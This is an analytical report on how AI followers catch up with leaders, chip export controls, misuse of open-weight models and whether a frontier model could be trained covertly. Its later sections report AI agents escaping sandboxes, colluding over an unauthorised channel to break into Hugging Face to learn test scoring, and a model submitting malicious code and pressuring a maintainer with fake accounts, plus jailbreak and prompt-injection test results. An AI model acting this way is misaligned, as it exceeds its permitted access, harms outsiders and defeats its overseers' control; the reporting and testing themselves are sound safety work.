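- A developer invests i dollars in computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations, b, the money buys: b = f_h(i).
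- The quality of the developer's algorithms determines the performance, p, that it gets from those operations: p = f_a(b).
- Performance therefore depends on investment through both: p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The performance per dollar of machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for the photograph test every nine months. These gains multiply (*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2020), so over four years they would cut the cost by a factor of about 160, close to the actual fall from $1,000 to $5.

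This progress has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance each year. When a leading lab trains the first model with some new ability, a mid-sized company might be able to match it a year or two later, and eventually a hobbyist could too. But the lab benefits from the same progress, and by then it has a better model.

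A leader can stay ahead even if everyone has the same algorithms and nobody's budget grows. In practice, the biggest investors have raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. The lead shrinks when performance on a task can't improve much further. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and everyone else could catch up. Followers can also skip the cost of training altogether when leaders publish their models' weights.

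### How long a smaller budget should delay a follower

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. They put the test scores of 179 models on a single scale and used three generations of Meta's Llama models to measure how much a model improves when its developer adds only computing power. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data.

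Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and a follower can afford one twentieth of that. To match the model, the follower has to wait until algorithms are 20 times as efficient. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, that takes ln 20 / ln 6 ≈ 1.67 years, or about 20 months. By then, the leader could use the same algorithms to get 20 times as much from its own 10²⁶ operations. If both budgets stay the same, the follower remains about 20 months behind.

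Algorithms become only 1.8 times as efficient in four months, so a follower four months behind would need 55% of the leader's training compute. The table shows the same calculation for other rates that Ho and colleagues found.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis of the estimate | Lag with 1/20 of the leader's compute | Lag with 1/5 of the leader's compute | Share of compute needed for a four-month lag |
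|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Llama 2 models only | 26 months | 14 months | 63% |
| 6-fold | Average of the three Llama generations | 20 months | 11 months | 55% |
| 9-fold | Same average, counting only the most efficient models of each date | 16 months | 9 months | 48% |
| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 models only | 12 months | 6 months | 37% |

The rate of progress in algorithms is very uncertain, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold a year. But even at 50-fold, a follower with one twentieth of the compute would be nine months behind, so faster progress alone cannot explain a lag of four months.

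Ho and colleagues also assume that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more. A follower with little computing power would then gain less from these improvements and fall further behind than the table suggests, which makes the short lags harder to explain.

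The follower has a slightly shorter wait if it has one twentieth of the leader's money rather than one twentieth of its compute, because chips also get cheaper. If chip performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years, the wait falls from 20 months to 17. Export controls are meant to keep Chinese developers from benefiting from better chips in this way.

### DeepSeek's efficient training run

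Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the short lags. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because part of their ability comes from the computing used to train the original model. A follower that trains on Claude's answers can therefore catch up sooner than the waiting times in the table suggest. But if distillation saves weeks or a few months, as the evidence so far suggests, it cannot shorten a 20-month lag to four months.

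Better algorithms could have a larger effect on how long a follower takes to catch up. The table assumes that the leader and follower have equally good ones. If the leader had a secret technique that tripled its efficiency, a follower would need another seven months. A follower with better algorithms than the leader's would need less time.

DeepSeek showed how large such differences can be. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Meta had used more than 11 times as many for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, and DeepSeek's model did better on most tests. At a sixfold yearly rate of progress, five months would account for only a factor of about two. Much of the rest came from the model's design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights to process each piece of text. DeepSeek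 published the design, so other followers could adopt it.

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.79 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips, which is far higher than two months' rent. Many people mistook the figure for the full cost of building the model and concluded that anyone could now match the leading labs cheaply. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

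The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run with a known method, but a poor guide to what a company needs to spend to develop that method.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders assumed

The gap in computing power between followers and leaders may also be smaller than people think, at least for a single training run. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

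At the speed of DeepSeek's chips, 10²⁶ operations would take about 85 million chip-hours, which would cost $170 million to rent. A follower that needed 55% of that computing power would need about 21,000 H800s for three months. That is a lot of chips for a start-up, but not for Alibaba or a start-up that rents from a large cloud company.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, says the disclosed total includes the later stages of training. But the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded that total, Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply. Other labs usually keep their figures secret, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

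A single training run also uses only part of a lab's computing power. The leading labs use many more chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a follower can come close to matching the computing power behind one model while having far less overall. I doubt that any one cause explains why followers lag less than expected. Smaller runs, shared methods and distillation each take months off the expected lag, and nobody outside the companies has the figures to separate their effects.

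Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in Claude's abilities. For example, Anthropic's first three mid-sized models of the 3.5 to 3.7 generation were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning made much of the difference. A follower can make similar gains without a larger initial training run, though reinforcement learning also needs computing power.

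If Anthropic's lead comes mainly from algorithms, followers could catch up by hiring the right people or making the same discoveries, and chip limits would matter less. But Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. McCandlish expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms. The labs with the most chips could then run the most AI systems as researchers, which would give them an advantage in algorithms too.

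### What the American rules now cover

The first US export controls, in October 2022, stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek bought some before the US government restricted the H800 too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

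Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could legally rent chips in other countries that they could not buy. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a US agency began mapping these rentals, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. On 19 November 2026 the government restricted them with a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its main provisions are these:

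- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China.
- Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
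- Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the rental limits.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a "large amount" at 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. If those 760 chips ran at the speed of DeepSeek's, a company could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 run in about five months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost 13 years. The rule therefore blocks frontier-sized training but allows smaller models to be trained. A company cannot avoid the threshold simply by splitting a large run among several sites, because the rule combines the processing performance of data centres that are linked and work as one.

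SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It thinks Chinese developers may train their models at home and use foreign data centres to serve customers.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese ones

Training in China is possible partly because many restricted chips are already there. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so this would be equivalent to around a million H100s. A tenth of that number could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in five weeks.

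Chinese developers could not easily do this, because the chips belong to many owners, who use them for other work. The total is also one research firm's estimate, and court cases have established much smaller amounts. In one case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme that involved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that since 2024 American authorities have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, but an investigation does not prove that the company broke the law.

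China's own chips are a weaker substitute for Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. In January 2026, Z.ai released an image model trained entirely on Huawei hardware, but it was much smaller than a frontier language model.

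### Whether the limits slowed anyone down

Chinese developers have said repeatedly that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to its having less training compute than the leading closed models. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a month later that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American labs could devote far more to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American labs within three to five years at 20% or less.

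Companies may exaggerate a shortage to win government support or excuse a disappointing model. DeepSeek's statement about V3.2 is more convincing because it names a specific weakness that less training would likely cause.

Some people argue that the limits backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient. DeepSeek did adapt to its restricted chips. Its engineers set aside part of each H800 chip to manage the traffic between chips, which helped compensate for their slow connections. They also trained with less precise numbers, which takes less memory and time.

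Developers with plenty of chips also have reason to train efficiently, because any saving in computing power lets them run more experiments or build a better model. Anthropic can buy the best chips and believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. DeepSeek would have had the same incentive with more chips. Its shortage probably affected which problems its engineers worked on more than how hard they looked for savings.

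Comparing companies in different countries also suggests that chips only partly explain why followers lag. Amazon designs its own AI chips and can buy Nvidia's without restriction, yet in early December its Ergo model was almost twice as far behind the frontier as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot might have been even closer to the frontier with Amazon's hardware.

The limits have probably slowed Chinese developers, mostly by leaving them fewer chips for experiments and customers. No one knows by how much, and the evidence so far comes only from a period when companies could rent chips abroad and get smuggled ones. Models that Chinese companies begin training after February 2027 will show more about what happens when renting becomes difficult.

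### Training over the internet

Volunteers and small companies have also tried to get around the shortage by combining chips in many places. Normally, the chips training a model sit in one building and exchange their results after every small step, which requires extremely fast connections. In 2023, Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo that needs far less traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then sends the others the changes in its weights. The sites average the changes and start the next round from the same weights.

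The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines in five countries. In early 2026 a project called Templar completed Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, in the largest such run up to that time. Anyone with powerful data-centre chips could join and earn a cryptocurrency, but home computers were not sufficient.

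Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but a seventh as many as DeepSeek-V3. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a group with Templar's computing power would need about three years to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations, about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B used.

Better communication methods can make it easier to connect distant chips, but someone still has to supply the chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 200 times as much computing as Templar assembled, and the owners of that many chips could usually earn more by renting them out.

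## Whether freely downloadable models have led to more harm

Few people can gather enough chips to train a frontier model, but anyone can download an open-weight one, and some attackers have done so. The added harm is much harder to estimate because investigators rarely say which model an attacker used, and several of the best-documented incidents involved closed models.

### Which safeguards survive release

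Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor or ban the people who run copies. AISI points out that the developer also cannot make them use classifiers, which are separate programs that check questions and answers for signs of misuse. Companies that offer an open-weight model as a service can add their own checks, but a criminal can pick a less careful host or run the model on a rented machine.

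Trained refusals do survive, because they are part of the weights, but they are easy to remove. Safety training usually teaches a model to decline certain requests without erasing what it knows, so a short round of further training can undo it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that even techniques meant to resist such retraining fail within several hundred steps or fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.)

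A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Anyone who later wants the model to have that knowledge must find the material and train the model on it, because there is no hidden knowledge for retraining to recover.

### Models that never learned the dangerous part

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at EleutherAI and AISI, tested this approach on biology. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon. A simple program then flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main collection.

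The strict version of the experiment removed every document the program had flagged. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the documents flagged in the data for the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back, which cut the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions that experts had written as harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. The model trained on unfiltered text got about half of them right, where guessing would get a quarter. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but just as well on unrelated subjects.

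Next, the researchers attacked their own models by retraining them on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million English words) of retraining, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood.

Filtering has a serious gap, though, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example by connecting it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It helped, but none of their defences held against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology it had been allowed to learn.

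Hacking is harder to filter out than virology, because a programmer who repairs software needs many of the same skills as someone who attacks it. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from both the training text and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep the model's general coding ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

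| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker retraining the model to reverse the cuts would have little to restore, since the released model could already do four-fifths of the tasks.

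Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what was already available. By its own figures it succeeded, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's. Safety may not have been its only motive. About a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, according to the Reuters report that InternetUA summarises.

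### How often open models help with harmful requests

In September 2025 the US agency NIST published the best-known comparison of how models respond to malicious users, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It covers three DeepSeek models (R1, a revised R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). The testers sent the models openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

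That difference is huge, but openness alone doesn't explain it, because gpt-oss is open-weight too. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12% for the American models, which suggests that gpt-oss refused about as reliably as the closed ones. OpenAI evidently put more work into refusals than DeepSeek did. The test did not cover retraining, which could remove the refusals from gpt-oss as well.

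The conditions may also have favoured the closed models. TechRepublic reports that the testers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, so the tests left out any filters that the company uses on its website. Outsiders normally reach GPT-5 and Claude only through their developers' systems, with the filters in place. The American government also had an interest in the outcome. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

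The evaluation also covered risks to people who use a model honestly. An agent reading a web page or an email may come across instructions that an attacker has planted. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole their users' login details. These attacks harm the people who chose the model, so a business that adopts a cheap open model takes on a risk separate from that of criminals downloading it.

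Newer tests show little improvement. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro had safeguards against dangerous requests, but that three fairly simple kinds of attack defeated them 98 to 100% of the time. The model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under these attacks. FAR.AI attacked the model through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have used classifiers and bans, so the weakness was partly DeepSeek's choice and not only a result of publishing the weights. Kimi K3's safeguards had also failed to stop that model from attempting attacks in the July test by CAISI and AISI.

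None of these tests measures harm, because a model may comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or that the user could have found in a manual.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near future. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

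Soon afterwards, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer access to closed models without the developers' permission, much as the networks that served Chinese distillers did.

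This is the most authoritative public statement that open models have contributed to real attacks. But the NCSC did not say how many attackers used an open model and how many used a reseller. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but the NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The timing fits the idea that open-weight models were partly responsible. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, and Z.ai had scheduled the release of GLM-5.3's weights for late August. But a hacking tool called Artex came out the same summer, which makes it hard to separate the causes.

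A Chinese engineer released Artex as a tool for testing a network's defences. It directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in, from looking for weak points to copying data. The FBI calls it an "open-source" platform, but the software contains no model, so the user has to connect it to one. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that it works with any large language model. An attack with Artex therefore doesn't show that the attacker used an open-weight model.

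The FBI's alert of 13 November, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists some of the damage. Thieves used Artex against South Korean financial institutions and took the personal information of roughly 67,000 people. Attackers who had compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected organisations. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The alert does not identify the model in either case.

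Governments use the tool too. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it to speed up their existing methods, including Salt Typhoon, which has links to the Chinese state. American officials believe that hackers tied to China used Artex in recent breaches of CIA and FBI systems, according to Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (6 December 2026). It isn't clear how serious those breaches were, and officials have not said which model the hackers connected to it. A Chinese intelligence service could presumably obtain a capable model even if no one published its weights.

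On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from Artex to similar tools. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers had been using them against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure since at least October, with people still choosing the targets and supervising the work. The warning did not include victims' names or the number of incidents.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is nearly eight times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, and The Wall Street Journal has linked Artex to hacks in Japan. The figures do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, or attacks that used open models from those that used closed ones.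 One attack on a shared supplier can also lead many organisations to file reports.

So much alarm can lead people to blame AI for disruptions it had no part in. In mid-November, within days of the FBI's first alert, Microsoft's email service, American air traffic and several large banks all had disruptions. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence linking any of them to Artex.

### Cases in which an open model is known

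Investigators have identified an open model in a few cases. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software, emailed to government officials, that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands for searching a computer and copying documents. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. The commands were simple, and a competent hacker could have written them in advance. The software also reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, so Hugging Face could in principle have blocked its access.

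Criminals have used open models to build chatbots that they sell to one another. WormGPT, which appeared on criminal forums in 2023, was reportedly built on GPT-J, an early EleutherAI model. Two years later, the security company Cato Networks found newer versions running on both Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and xAI's closed model, Grok.

Armed forces have also adapted open models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to China's army had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce it. Publication clearly mattered, since Meta would have been very unlikely to sell the Chinese army access to a closed model. But the Llama model was far behind the most capable models by then, and Reuters' report did not show that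 anyone had used ChatBIT in an operation.

In October 2025, Reuters reported that Norinco, an arms maker owned by the Chinese state, had presented a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek. Publishing the weights may have made no difference in that case, because DeepSeek is also a Chinese company.

The strongest evidence of harm from downloadable models concerns images, not text. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child sexual abuse online, examined a single dark-web forum and found nearly 3,000 AI-generated images that broke British law. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk from open image generators to be considerable.

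### What closed models have done

People misuse closed models too, and their developers have published far more detail about it. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the second case. According to The Next Web, the company's September 2026 report also described misuse of Claude for surveillance and weapons.

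Anthropic banned the accounts after it found the attacks, and in the November case it warned the affected organisations. Nobody could have responded this way to someone running Qwen on a private machine. Still, Claude's safeguards did not stop either campaign from causing damage before the bans.

Closed models have also attacked real systems without being told to. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all accessed outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

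The largest of these incidents was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through a message board they had no permission to use. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test would score them.

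In another July test, run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its hacking safeguards. AISI says no harm resulted. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make the model attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

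The open-weight model Kimi K3 did something similar in August, with milder results. Frontier Security, an American company, said that the model had escaped from AISI's sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing software. It apparently went online to look for the answers to the test. Unlike the American models, it did not try to break into anyone else's systems, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that the model's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model".

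Singer combined two separate problems. One is a model leaving its sandbox against its operator's wishes, and the other is a model without refusals doing what a malicious operator wants. The closed models that escaped generally had stronger refusals than Kimi K3, but those refusals did not prevent the escapes.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

Misuse of closed models is easier to detect, so these cases don't show that closed models are more dangerous. Anthropic knows about the attacks on 17 and 30 organisations because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. Someone who runs an open model privately leaves no such record, so the public learns of an attack only if investigators recover the attacker's software or server. Closed models also have far more users, and nobody knows what share of either kind's users are criminals.

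The escapes are even weaker evidence about whether weights should be public. All of them happened during tests, some with safeguards switched off, and they depended on the model's abilities and how well the testers had sealed the environment. Publishing a model's weights would not change how it behaves in a sandbox. Publication matters afterwards, because Moonshot cannot recall the Kimi K3 weights it has released.

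Even a complete list of attacks that used open models would not show how much harm those models added, because someone who could not download Kimi K3 might have carried out the same attack with resold access to Claude. The marginal-risk test is meant to account for such alternatives. The NCSC mentions both sources, which suggests that attackers can often switch between them. Resold access is not a perfect substitute, because Anthropic can ban a reseller's accounts and refuse the most harmful requests. An attacker with an open model has neither problem and, at DeepSeek's prices, may pay very little.

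Attackers use open models, which probably make some attacks cheaper and harder to interrupt. There is no good public evidence either way on whether these models caused most of the rise in autumn 2026. The record is also short, since open-weight models that could complete a simulated attack on a company network have existed only since July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been public for about a month.

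Investigators could reduce the uncertainty fairly easily. Artex needs a connection to a model, so a server recovered from an attacker may well show which model Artex used. If the FBI and the NCSC published that detail for each case, even without naming the victims, outsiders could at least count how often attackers relied on open weights.

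## Whether a powerful model could be built in secret

Investigators can sometimes trace an attack to Qwen or Claude because those models are public. A government could instead train its own model in secret. As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a hidden project to build a frontier model, but this is only partly reassuring because a well-hidden project would leave no public record. A better way to judge whether such a project is feasible is to estimate the chips, electricity and people it would need, and how likely outsiders would be to notice them.

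### Secret models and secret projects

Most secrecy in AI concerns what a known project has produced, whereas covert development hides the project itself. In 2022 outsiders knew that Anthropic was building language models, but few had used Claude. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. A month later the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public knows who does this work, but very little about what the models do in classified use.

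A large state programme could be public. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from a commission that advises the US Congress, openly recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but an AI version on that scale would probably have to take chips from companies and customers, who would notice. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that putting the country's computing under one organisation would alone allow larger training runs about a year sooner.

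### What is known about state programmes

The Chinese army's purchasing documents are among the best public evidence of what it is doing with AI. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of them from a three-year period. The documents show that the army was buying advanced American chips and AI models trained on American chips or distilled from American models.

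Some of the known purchases are tiny. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million, while obscuring ties to military and intelligence bodies. Even if all 56 were as fast as Nvidia's H100, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than 140 years on them.

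Other evidence points to military connections but doesn't show what the computers are used for. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) found that 88 of the 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres had ties to the military or defence industry, or were under sanctions. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suspects that a military complex of about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing, which shows signs of underground construction, is hiding an AGI programme. But Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

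The best-known programmes in Russia and the Gulf are public. Sberbank, which the Russian state controls, sells the GigaChat models. The United Arab Emirates published the weights of its Falcon 180B model in 2023, and Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, in 2025. These governments want customers and prestige, which they could not get from a hidden model. They might also run secret projects, but no public evidence shows that they do.

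Journalists revealed one military model in March 2025, when The Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had built a chatbot-like model from intercepted Palestinian conversations. It was a specialised tool, far from the frontier. Armed forces have mostly adapted models that others built, as Chinese researchers did with Llama, which is much cheaper than training a frontier model. A state would need a secret frontier project only if it wanted something that public models could not provide.

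### The chips and electricity a hidden run needs

Consider a run of 10²⁶ operations that has to finish in 100 days. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives the H100's top speed as 989 trillion operations a second. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, an H100 completes about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.
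2. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so one chip completes about 3.42 × 10²¹ operations.
3. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3.42 × 10²¹ gives about 29,000 chips.
4. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, the chips draw about 41 megawatts.

That is as much electricity as 34,000 average American homes use. Parshall allows more for cooling, which would raise the total to about 47 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site with computing power equal to 199,000 H100s cost $9 billion. At the same price per chip, the hidden site would cost about $1.3 billion.

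If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a team could get the same performance a year later with a sixth of the operations. The figures in the table are for a team that learns about the new methods and still takes 100 days.

| Years later | Operations needed | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,900 | 7 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 810 | 1.1 MW |
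| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 135 | 0.2 MW |

The sixfold rate is very uncertain, but any steady gain reduces the size of the project needed. The leading labs benefit from the same progress, so a small hidden project would only match older leading models. That would not be enough for a government that wanted to overtake the United States, but it might be enough for one that only wanted a model able to attack power grids, if leading models had had that ability for a few years.

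The final training run is also only part of the work, as the cost of developing GPT-3 showed. A hidden team that had to find its own methods would need more chips or more time. But a team that started from published weights could skip most of the initial training, so the table does not apply to it.

### Satellite images and electricity records

Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling equipment, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts. A site of that size can fit roughly 10,000 H100s into as little as 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers or cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment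 for about 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and the equipment for 100 chips is unremarkable.

The site in the calculation above would therefore stand out today, but an equally capable site might not stand out a year later. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that outsiders cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively hides them.

Thermal images help show whether a facility is running. Stanford HAI describes an exercise in which analysts used them to conclude that a dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably operating again. Thermal images of a data centre can show that its machines are working, but not what they are computing.

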